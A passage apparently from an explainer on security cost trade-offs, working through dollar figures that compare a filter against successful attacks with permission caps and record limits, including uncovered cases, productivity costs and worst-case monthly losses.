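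Real caps don't cover every case. If one successful attack in ten involves something the permissions don't cover, the company can expect 1.5 losses of $10,000 and 13.5 losses of $200, for a total of $17,700. The uncovered cases account for $15,000 of that, so finding and closing those gaps would be the best next step. Halving the filter's misses would save $8,850, which is more than it would save under a perfect cap.

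Permissions also cost money in ordinary use. If 20 employees a day reach the record limit while doing legitimate work and each loses 15 minutes, the company loses 150 hours over 30 days, or $9,000 at $60 an hour. This is more than the $3,000 that remains under a perfect cap, but far less than the $147,000 the cap saves.

The averages also don't show how bad a single month could be. An average loss of $10,000 per success might mean that 14 of 15 successes cost nothing and one costs $150,000. A better filter would make the $150,000 loss less frequent but no smaller. A cap limits the loss even in a month when the filter fails completely.
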